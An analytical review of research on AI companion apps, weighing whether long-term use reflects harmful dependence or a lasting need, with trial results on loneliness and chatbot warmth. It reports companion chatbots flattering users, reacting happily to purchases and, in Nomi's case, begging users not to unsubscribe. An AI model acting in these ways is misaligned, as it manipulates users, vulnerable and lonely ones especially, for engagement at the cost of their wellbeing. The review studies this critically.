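Companies' intentions are easier to judge from an app's fixed features than from its chatbot's replies, because a feature such as a daily bonus has to be built deliberately, while a language model can learn clinginess from novels.

The five companion apps that Rauh and colleagues examined in November 2025 all encouraged people to return regularly. Besides the daily bonuses described earlier, Linky and Paradot gave users free currency for turning on notifications, and HiWaifu suggested similar characters whenever someone closed a chat. Linky also ranked users by how much they used various features, and it placed its daily bonus on the subscription screen, so people who came to collect the bonus also saw the subscription offer. Replika showed users the companion's "diary" of what it had done and thought while they were away.

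These features show that the companies want users to return, but not that returning is bad for anyone. Many mobile games also have daily bonuses. The researchers sometimes disagreed about when an ordinary sales technique became manipulative, and they didn't measure how much any feature increased use.

Some features tie the relationship to sales. Replika shows the user's companion behind its subscription offers, and the companion reacts happily when the user buys it something. When the researchers told each companion that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, most expressed sadness or asked why, and Nomi's begged them not to go. The researchers sent this message only once per app, so they can't say how typical the responses were.

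## How can harmful dependence be told apart from a lasting need?

Someone who has talked to a companion AI every evening for three years may have benefited the whole time, or may have stopped benefiting long ago and found it hard to quit. To tell which, we need some idea of when long use is reasonable.

### The case for lasting use

Many needs never end, so relying on something for a long time is not in itself a failure. A short-sighted person wears glasses for life, and people rely on the same friends for decades. Someone who is lonely because of a permanent illness or the death of a partner also has good reason to keep using whatever helps.

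Some people would have no company without an AI companion. For them, a companion can be better than nothing even if it isn't as good as a friend. In interviews for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), people in relationships with AI suggested that companions could also help the elderly and patients with Alzheimer's disease. As a TechRadar headline puts it, "Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful."

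Other users have friends and want a companion anyway. One participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), who had healthy relationships, objected to "the assumption that you must not be able to get along with people". In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, members stress that they chose these relationships and reject the idea that the relationships are pathological substitutes for real ones. On this view, adults may choose their own comforts without having to prove that those comforts improve them.

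A chatbot may give real comfort even if it can't be a friend, just as a novel can comfort a reader without feeling anything. Critics often argue that a chatbot can't be a friend because it feels nothing, though Weijers and Munn, in *Human-AI friendship*, reject the requirement that a friend must feel love or something like it.

### The case against relationships that never end

Muldoon and Parke call the conflict between profit and users' recovery the "engagement-wellbeing paradox", but they accept that companies can also do well by selling something people value. A company's interests conflict with a user's when the attachment that keeps the user paying also leaves them worse off.

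They describe three ways this can happen. Constant affirmation can make the companion a person's main way of managing their feelings, which makes it harder to leave. The company controls a relationship in which only the user can get hurt. And because the companion is so easy to be with, users may stop practicing the skills they need with people, and end up coping with loneliness just well enough that it continues.

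This is a theoretical argument, and Muldoon and Parke say it doesn't apply to every user. It is more convincing for someone like a shy student, who might otherwise make friends, than for someone with no realistic prospect of company. Muldoon and Parke would answer that many people lack company because governments have neglected mental health care and community life. That may be true, but taking away the companion wouldn't restore either.

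A separate objection is that these relationships have no natural endpoint. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realized that his companion's existence depended on him and worried about what would happen to it if he could no longer talk to it. But they concede that people suffer greatly when human relationships end, and that it's unclear whether a relationship that ends is less harmful than one that doesn't. The lack of an endpoint removes an occasion when people might have reconsidered the relationship, though it isn't itself a harm.

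The two sides disagree about whether companion AI is more like glasses or headache pills. Wearing glasses doesn't make a person's eyesight worse, but taking some painkillers too often causes headaches, which leads people to take more. People return to both products for years, so long-term use alone doesn't distinguish harmful dependence from a lasting need. In terms of the earlier habit model, the question is whether using a companion reduces a person's underlying need for company, deepens it or leaves it unchanged.

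### Five criteria and where each one misleads

**Informed choice.** We can ask whether someone uses a companion more than they would if they understood its effects, as when they would cut down after learning that late conversations were ruining their sleep. This test allows for unusual tastes, but judging by behavior alone can mislead, since a smoker may know the risks and keep smoking while wanting to quit. The evidence on companions' long-term effects is also too thin to say with much confidence what an informed user would choose.

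**Endorsement on reflection.** We can also ask whether people, thinking calmly, are glad they have the habit. Many smokers are not. But shame can make people disown something that helps them. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that shame was prominent among the chatbot users interviewed, although chatbots had also given people confidence and taught them skills. Flattery can make people endorse a habit that harms them. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, suggests that they may value replies that make them feel understood, whether or not those replies help them judge a situation well. A user whose companion says every night that the relationship is good for them may come to believe it.

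**Wanting and liking.** Feeling a stronger pull to use a companion while enjoying it less suggests harmful dependence, and Kirk and colleagues' trials looked for this pattern. But depression can reduce people's enjoyment of everything, so a depressed person may turn to a companion more and enjoy it less without the companion being the cause. The criterion can also miss harm, since someone may love the conversations that are causing them to lose their job.

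**Displacement.** An hour with a companion matters less if it replaces television than if it replaces sleep, work or time with other people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes an approach based on lost control, bad consequences and the displacement of valued activities rather than frequent use. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said that talking to her companion made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. But people who fall in love with another person also neglect their friends and lose sleep, and someone who withdraws from a bully is better off. Companion use can also lead to human contact, as it did for a woman in *The AI Amplifier Effect* who became less isolated by joining a community of other users.

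**Distress or relapse when access ends.** When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support. Distress shows that the bond mattered, but not that it was harmful, just as grief over losing a good friend doesn't show that the friendship was an addiction. Relapse is better evidence, provided that the person wanted to stop for their own reasons. Someone who gives up glasses for a day to please a critic and then puts them back on hasn't relapsed. A lack of distress can also mislead, because the user may have moved to another app.

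Since each criterion can mislead, we need evidence for both parts of the definition of dependence before calling someone dependent. Regret and failed attempts to stop are evidence that use is hard to reduce. Fading enjoyment and the loss of sleep, work or friends are evidence that use no longer brings a matching benefit.

### How questionnaires turn signs into scores

Chatbot addiction is not an official psychiatric diagnosis, so researchers borrow from related conditions. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5-TR, recognizes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as needing more study, according to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. The World Health Organization's classification, the ICD-11, recognizes both gambling and gaming disorders.

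The two systems define a gaming problem differently, as *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* explains. The American manual lists nine signs and requires at least five within a year:

- preoccupation with gaming
- withdrawal symptoms
- tolerance, or needing more to get the same effect
- loss of control
- loss of other interests
- continuing despite known problems
- deceiving others about the amount
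- gaming to escape
- damage to work, study or relationships

The ICD-11 has three core features: impaired control, giving gaming increasing priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences.

To build a questionnaire, researchers typically write a statement for each sign, ask people how strongly they agree and add up the answers. Many take an existing questionnaire and change the name of the product. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found questionnaires adapted from ones for computers, smartphones and social media. One study used items from a questionnaire for fast-food addiction.

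Some of these questionnaires mix loss of control with affection. Dagnino and colleagues cite a scale on which "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" count towards the same score. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), the statement "I regard this AI as my emotional companion" counts towards emotional dependence, so people score higher just for using a companion as its maker intends. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) includes the item "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available", which most people who wear glasses would also say about their glasses.

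Critics object that such questionnaires treat ordinary attachment as an illness. To make the point, Satchell, Fido and colleagues adapted well-known social media addiction scales in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, replacing the references to social media with "spending time with friends". They gave the 37 items to 807 people and, using a scoring rule common in the field, classed 69% of them as addicted to their friends. The rule counted anyone who chose at least "neither agree nor disagree" on more than half of the items, so a person who gave that neutral answer to every item would be classed as addicted.

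The satire exposes a bad cutoff and careless wording, but some items may still identify people in trouble. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,761 adolescents in Spain in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*. Relapse, withdrawal, conflict and using social media to change one's mood were associated with more depression, anxiety and loneliness, while thinking about social media a lot and wanting more of it were associated with less. A single total score therefore combines signs associated with more distress and signs associated with less. The survey can't show cause. Using a product to feel better is also a doubtful warning sign for companions, since much of their purpose is comfort.

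In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue that research on ChatGPT "addiction" lacks strong evidence of impaired control or damage to people's lives. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* replies that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people. Its analysis of 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use found reports of conflict and relapse. These reports show that some people feel unable to stop, but forum posts can't establish how many.

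Researchers who read people's conversations don't have to rely on self-reports, but they still have to decide what counts as a warning sign. Nguyen and colleagues looked for 14 behaviors related to overreliance in 114 conversation records from Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one in 63% of the records, but observable harm in only 10.5%. The most common behavior was sharing one's private life, but under the coding rules in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, sharing deeply personal information is not enough to count as attachment.

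Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behavior establishes dependence. The most worrying behaviors were rare in their records. Compulsive return appeared once, and statements by users that they didn't need to talk to others appeared five times. But half of the records with usable dates covered no more than a few hours, which is too short to show much about compulsive return. Users may also never mention lost sleep or canceled plans in their conversations.

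### Two users with the same hours

Two invented users, Joan and Callum, each talk to the same companion app for two hours every evening. Joan is 74 and housebound with heart failure. Her daughter phones on Sundays. Callum is 23 and started using the app after a breakup. He used to play football on Thursdays but now makes excuses not to go.

| Criterion | Joan | Callum |
|---|---|---|
| Informed choice | Would carry on if she knew the effects | Would cut down if he saw how his sleep and friendships had changed |
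| Endorsement on reflection | Glad of it, but too embarrassed to tell her daughter | Thinks he should stop, but defends it when friends ask |
| Wanting and liking | Looks forward to it and enjoys it | Opens the app more readily and finds the conversations dull |
| Displacement | Watches less television | Sleeps less and sees his friends less |
| Loss of access | Would be heartbroken | Has deleted the app twice and reinstalled it within days |

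Callum is dependent. He has tried to stop and failed, and he is losing things he values for conversations he no longer enjoys. Joan would probably be more upset than Callum at losing access, but she relies on something that works, so distress at losing access doesn't distinguish harmful dependence from a lasting need.

A questionnaire based on the nine gaming signs could easily misclassify Joan as harmfully dependent, because she shows five of them. She thinks about her evening conversation during the day, feels low when the service is down, wants longer conversations than she used to, uses them to escape from her illness and hides them from her daughter. A good clinician would also ask whether the habit was damaging her life. The three ICD-11 features work better here, because Callum has all of them and Joan has none.

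Even these judgments could change with more information. If Callum's friends had dropped him before he installed the app, the companion might be a refuge rather than the reason he is alone. If Joan's contentment led her daughter to phone less often, the companion would have reduced Joan's human contact without her noticing.

A company can't tell from time in the app whether a subscriber's use comes from a lasting need or from the product's inducement. In the earlier habit model, weekly use settled at twice the sum of the two. Joan's 14 hours could come from a need of 7 and no inducement, and Callum's 14 from a need of 4 and an inducement of 3. Without the inducement, Callum would settle at 8 hours.

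Real users vary in a similar way. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) sorted active users of companion chatbots into seven groups. About 23% were in a group with average use and low loneliness, while 28% were in two groups with average use and high loneliness. Another 18% used companions heavily and were less lonely than average. The researchers called them "Fulfilled Dependent Users", though "dependent" may be the wrong word for some of them. This grouping doesn't show whether the chatbots had made anyone more or less lonely.

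Tracking hours over time may not help either. If Joan's daughter moved abroad and phoned less, Joan might start talking to her companion for three hours a day. Callum might stay at two because he has no more free time. A company that looked for rising use would flag Joan and miss Callum.

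## Do companions relieve loneliness, and do they leave people more dependent?

People usually feel less lonely just after talking to a companion. There is much less evidence that the relief lasts. In the habit model described earlier, only lasting relief would lead people to use a companion less.

### Relief after one conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence for short-term relief. In one experiment, online workers spent 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot, chatting with a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group chatted with a chatbot they believed was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

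| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about seven points, as much as another person did. That person was a stranger doing the same paid task, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension question, but including those recruits didn't change the pattern.

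Some of the relief comes from the companion itself, not just from having something to do for 15 minutes. In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues used the same language model to run three chatbots: a caring companion, a businesslike assistant, and one that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't fall with the third. People felt far more "heard" by the companion, which seemed to explain most of its advantage, so the warmth that worries critics of companion AI is also part of why people find it comforting.

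Asking people about loneliness before and after a chat might prompt them to report an improvement, so De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment, with 713 people, in which they asked only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 26 points among those who had talked to the companion, compared with 37 among those who had used the limited chatbot.

### Does the relief build up?

De Freitas and colleagues also followed people for a week. In one group, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each conversation. In the other, 362 people only rated their loneliness once a day. Conversations reduced loneliness by about six points on average, with the largest drop on the first day.

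But the relief didn't build up from day to day. Loneliness ratings both before and after the conversations fell by about 0.9 points a day over the week, compared with about 1.4 in the group that never used the chatbot. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily questions caring. The control group averaged about 37 on the second day and 33 on the fifth, while the chatbot group averaged about 37 before its conversations over the whole week. This rough comparison shows no sign that talking to a chatbot made people less lonely at the start of the next day.

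De Freitas later described the relief as acute rather than durable. Brief relief can still be worthwhile, just as a meal is worthwhile though it relieves hunger for only a few hours. But when relief is brief, a company can sell it every evening without reducing the customer's need for it the next day.

### Trials lasting two to six weeks

Longer trials have compared companions with other daily activities. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day, some texted a chatbot called Sam, some texted a student they didn't know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and express care.

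Loneliness fell only among students who texted another student. Those who texted the chatbot, Sam, ended the trial as lonely as those who kept a journal. Li had expected the chatbot to help about as much as a fellow student, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a statement from the team's university, UBC.

*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the chatbot Sam improved people's moods right after a conversation and expressed more empathy than the human partners. One explanation for why texting a stranger still worked better is that students expressed far more empathy towards each other than towards Sam, and caring for someone may reduce loneliness as much as receiving care. Another is that a fellow student can become a friend or invite you to a party. A third of the students with human partners exchanged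 contact details at the end, whereas very few of the others kept talking to Sam.

However, the human pairs had met briefly in person before texting, so the comparison wasn't only between a person and a machine. Most of the students also weren't very lonely at the start, which left little room for improvement. De Freitas adds that it's unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in social health, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

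This trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 77 people in each group, a simple comparison is likely to detect only a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, loneliness fell by only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations after a single conversation.

After one and two weeks, however, Replika users were more likely than those who played word games to say that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. They averaged about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 for the word-game group. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people, which could be good if it led users to call a friend. It could also mean that the companion had deepened the need it was supposed to meet. But the difference had disappeared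 by the end of the third week, so it is weak evidence for either interpretation.

The most favorable longer trial tested a companion designed for wellness. De Freitas, a co-author, reports that college students who used it for six weeks improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who didn't get the app. They also became less lonely and felt more connected to their university.

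This suggests that a companion can do more than comfort people for an evening. But students who receive nothing know they are missing out, and those who receive an app may expect it to help. The trials that gave the comparison group something to do, such as keeping a journal or playing word games, found no lasting relief. The wellness companion may have done better because of its design, or because its comparison group received nothing.

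### What OpenAI and MIT found about heavy use

In two linked studies from 2025, researchers at OpenAI and MIT looked at dependence on ChatGPT. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional content, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence.

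In the other study, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. As Guingrich and Graziano summarize the results, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialized slightly less. Those who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialized less and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. All of these effects were small.

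Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the changes over four weeks may have had nothing to do with it. People might socialize less in a given month because of the weather or exams. Long use may not have caused the dependence it was linked to, either. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but people decided for themselves how far to go beyond five minutes, and someone who was already having a bad month may have talked for longer because of it.

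A smaller trial was more reassuring. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, who asked 89 people to use a general chatbot for social and emotional conversations every day and 60 others to carry on as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to enjoy spending time with other people more.

### How Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth

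The most detailed evidence on dependence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who changed how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. They used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. While such a model processes text, it represents that text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of replies in which one reply sought a personal bond and the other avoided it. From these they learned a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that shifts the model from one kind of reply towards the other. At one layer of the model, they replaced the activations *h* with

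*h* + *λv*

Here *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the strength of the change. At *λ* = 1 the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and confided in users. At *λ* = −1 it was cold and formal, and at *λ* = 0 it behaved as usual. The researchers also used −0.5 and 0.5, making five versions in all.

The researchers could have used instructions such as "be warm" instead of steering the model, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

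Steering the chatbot toward warmth also made it more flattering. On a standard test, the rate of flattering answers rose from 37% at *λ* = −1.5 to 89% at *λ* = 1.5, a slightly wider range of *λ* than the researchers used in the trials. Because people who got a more relationship-seeking chatbot also got a more flattering one, the results can't fully separate the effects of the two traits.

The study included 3,534 British adults in two trials. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the version, whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, and whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

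### Liking less, wanting more

The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is engaging | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Chatbot is helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Difference stayed about the same |
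| Chatbot understands me | +10.3 | Fell in all versions, faster in relationship-seeking ones |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose in all versions, faster in relationship-seeking ones |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after the trial |

Over the weeks, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging, while those with the colder versions came to like them more. Yet people also became sadder when each week's conversations ended, especially those with the relationship-seeking chatbots. Kirk and colleagues see this as an early sign that how much people want the chatbots is diverging from how much they like them.

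The fall in liking was small. Participants' ratings of how engaging the relationship-seeking chatbots were dropped by 0.17 points per session, or about three points over the trial, and at the end they still found them more engaging than the colder versions. A new friend may also become less exciting as the friendship deepens. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in a healthy friendship would come to feel better understood, but participants in their trial felt less understood.

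Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot and a regular payment of £12 an hour. Losing the payment may have made some of them sorry to finish. Since everyone was paid at the same rate, the payment can't explain why sadness was greater with the relationship-seeking versions, but it may explain part of the rise across all five versions.

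The researchers also looked at participants' behavior. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or stay to say goodbye, without extra pay. Forty-four percent stayed. The odds of staying were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. The rate was highest for the moderately relationship-seeking version, but on average the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions didn't differ.

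### What the 23% means

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting by how sad people were when the conversations ended. To see whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals, the researchers estimated whether each person's ratings had risen or fallen over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
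| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who liked the chatbot less but wanted it more showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. That doesn't mean the chatbot made 23% of people dependent. The classification depends on the direction of each trend, so it includes people whose liking fell only slightly and whose sadness rose only slightly. The figure also covers all versions of the chatbot, including a cold one that discussed government policy.

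The pattern of wanting rising while liking falls isn't more common than expected by chance, either. Wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%. If the two trends were independent, both would occur in about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41), which is more than the 23% observed. Liking and wanting tended to move in the same direction.

The comparison between versions is better evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern, which implies rates of roughly 25% in the first group and 21% in the second. The researchers tested only whether relationship-seeking increased the pattern. Their estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly nine people in 100.

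The difference was larger when the chatbot both sought a relationship and discussed emotional topics, which is closest to how people use companions. One more person in every 11 showed the pattern than with a chatbot that avoided relationships and talked about politics. This larger difference also has much stronger statistical support, and it would affect many people if it held for a popular product.

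Even so, the trial measured only part of dependence as defined earlier. It tested for a benefit, but not for whether people found it hard to cut down. Participants were paid to keep going, which gave anyone who wanted to stop a reason to continue. The trial also couldn't show whether anyone would have used the chatbot for hours.

### No gain in health

Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health compared with a relationship-avoiding version. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores. The difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, and the difference in social health was 0.04, also consistent with zero. Unlike Guingrich and Graziano's trial, this one was large enough to rule out even a fairly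 small average effect.

As in Li's trial, people felt better right after a conversation. The relationship-seeking versions improved mood by 2.5 points more than the others, but this benefit shrank over the month.

People who discussed their emotions every day ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. This difference is so small that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had discussed emotions would have the lower score only about 52% of the time. The emotional conversations probably didn't harm people, since those who had them ended up about as well as people who had only a single session. The people who discussed politics improved a little, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something slightly better for people.

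The trial shows that making a chatbot more relationship-seeking doesn't improve health. It didn't test whether having a chatbot improves health, because every group had one.

The most relevant result for the theory of induced demand is that relationship-seeking chatbots made people more likely to want AI companionship in future, but did not make them healthier or lead them to find the chatbot more helpful. A single session had no such effect a month later. We would expect the increased interest if a chatbot's manner could create demand for AI companionship. But people may also want a companion after trying one because they enjoyed its company, and that could be an informed choice.

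### A year with Character.AI

Trials lasting a month can't show what happens to people who use a companion for years. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of those 439 had stopped using chatbots.

People who used Character.AI most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it later. They also tended to use it more for companionship and to tell it more about themselves. This fits a habit that grows with use, as in Becker and Murphy's theory of addiction. It also fits the simpler explanation that people with a strong, lasting wish for company used it heavily in both years.

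Participants who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the results support social displacement, the idea that time with a companion replaces time with people.

The associations were weak. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive than average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Someone who spent one standard deviation less time with people had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two, we estimate that intensive use lowers well-being by about 0.02 standard deviations through lost contact. Use at the first survey had no direct link to well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for later use and for well-being at the start.

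Nearly two-thirds of the original group also dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who came back had started with lower well-being and had used Character.AI less intensively than those who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences statistically, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured.

### Why lonely people may simply use more

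A panel study, which surveys the same people more than once, can show that heavy use and low well-being go together much more easily than it can show which came first. Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, so a user may have lost touch with friends because of Character.AI or turned to it after losing touch with them.

Accounting for well-being at the start doesn't solve this, because a person's life can change between surveys. Suppose a user's closest friend moves away six months after the first survey, and the user turns to the chatbot more often as a result. At the second survey, the user would report more chatbot use, less time with people and lower well-being, even if the chatbot had done no harm or had made the loss easier to bear.

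In a larger study, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial with the chatbot Sam, surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who used chatbots more were lonelier later, and people who were lonelier used chatbots more later. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were small and similar in size. He also warned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could be responsible for both.

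Random assignment avoids this problem, and the trials that used it haven't found clear displacement. Relationship-seeking didn't reduce social health in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and Replika didn't worsen relationships in Guingrich and Graziano's. But participants in those trials usually talked to a chatbot for only five to ten minutes a day, too little to replace much of a social life. A person who spends an hour and a half a day on Character.AI has to take that time from something else.

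### Whom the trials may miss

Most people in these trials were students or online volunteers who used a chatbot because researchers paid or asked them to. People who seek out a companion, such as those who download Replika after a divorce, may respond very differently.

Even a large trial can miss serious harm to a few people. Suppose that 1% of users are vulnerable, and that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot lowers their emotional health by a full standard deviation, a severe effect. The average across all users would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within Kirk and colleagues' margin of error of 0.05. Yet among ten million users, 100,000 people would be seriously worse off.

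Guingrich and Graziano classed 31 of the 78 Replika users who finished their trial as vulnerable, based on loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures. These users didn't report a greater effect on their social lives than the others did. That is mildly reassuring, but 31 people are too few to reveal a rare reaction, and someone in a crisis might not have joined a study with daily tasks and interviews.

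Paying participants also makes it hard to tell how much they want to use a companion, so their use after the payments stop is more informative. Four weeks after their trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked 65 people from each group whether they had carried on. Only 22% of the Replika group had used it again, while 62% of the other group had played more word games. Six of the 65 were still using Replika, and 26 of the 65 in the other group were still playing.

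For most people, three weeks with a leading companion app created less of a habit than Wordle did. This is evidence against the idea that companions hook almost anyone who tries them, but we can infer little from it about the minority who keep paying.

### What no trial has varied

None of these trials varied the company's commercial objective. The researchers changed a chatbot's manner, topics or voice, or whether people used one at all. Nobody compared the effects on users of a companion trained to keep subscribers with those of one trained to make people less lonely.

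Chai varied the training objective in its experiment with reward models but didn't measure users' loneliness or dependence. Kirk and colleagues measured the effects on people, but they chose the chatbot's behavior themselves instead of optimizing it for a commercial objective.

Their results suggest that a company that selected the version people found most engaging would also tend to select the one they became most attached to, even if it never measured attachment. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, around *λ* = 0.5, and lower at the most intense setting. Short tests would strengthen this tendency, because the relationship-seeking versions had an 11-point lead in the first session but only a four-point lead by the twentieth. When Kirk and colleagues tested 100 existing models, the typical one released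 in 2025 was at about *λ* = 0.28, and newer models were more relationship-seeking than older ones.

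## What should a companion be judged on instead of engagement?

A company that counts hours of use can't tell Joan, who benefits from her companion, from Callum, who wants to stop using his and can't. A better measure has to distinguish them, and keep doing so after the company starts choosing chatbots that score well on it.

### Why behavior is a poor guide to benefit

Companies usually infer what people want from their behavior. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

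Their model, which they wrote for feeds of posts and videos, divides a person into a reflective part and an impulsive part. Applied to a companion, each exchange is worth *v* to the reflective part until it has had enough, and costs *W*, the value of doing something else. After each exchange the reflective part wants another with probability *q*. The impulsive part carries on regardless with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. On average,

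net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

number of exchanges = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.4, four versions of a chatbot compare as follows.

| Version | *p* | *q* | Exchanges | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.0 |
| More tempting | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Most tempting | 0.67 | 0.80 | 7 | 0 |
| Better conversation | 0 | 0.86 | 7 | 2.8 |

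The last two versions produce equally long conversations, but only one of them helps the user. A company that measures only length can't tell which one it has built. Use would climb steadily as the company made the app more tempting, then collapse if it went beyond the most tempting version, because the user's reflective part would stop opening the app.

The model leaves out how past use changes what people want later, which was the subject of Becker and Murphy's theory. It therefore explains an evening that goes on too long better than a habit that deepens over a year.

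### What social media companies learned

Social media companies have experimented for years with signals other than engagement. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe a workshop where 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute compared their experience. They agreed that ranking posts by predicted engagement brings people back more than showing the newest first. Adding measures of quality often brings people back even more, but only after a delay.

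When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and grown. Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group of users. They were more active than other users a month later, but less active two years later. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks. A test that short would probably have given the wrong answer in both cases, even for a company that cared only about retention.

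Platforms also ask people about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, and train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Several platforms said that at least one such model was associated with better long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

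Changing how feeds rank posts typically shifted well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and a Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being after a major change to its feed. Companions might have larger effects, because the company controls every sentence and not just the order of other people's posts, but Kirk and colleagues found no effect on health when they changed a chatbot's whole manner for a month.

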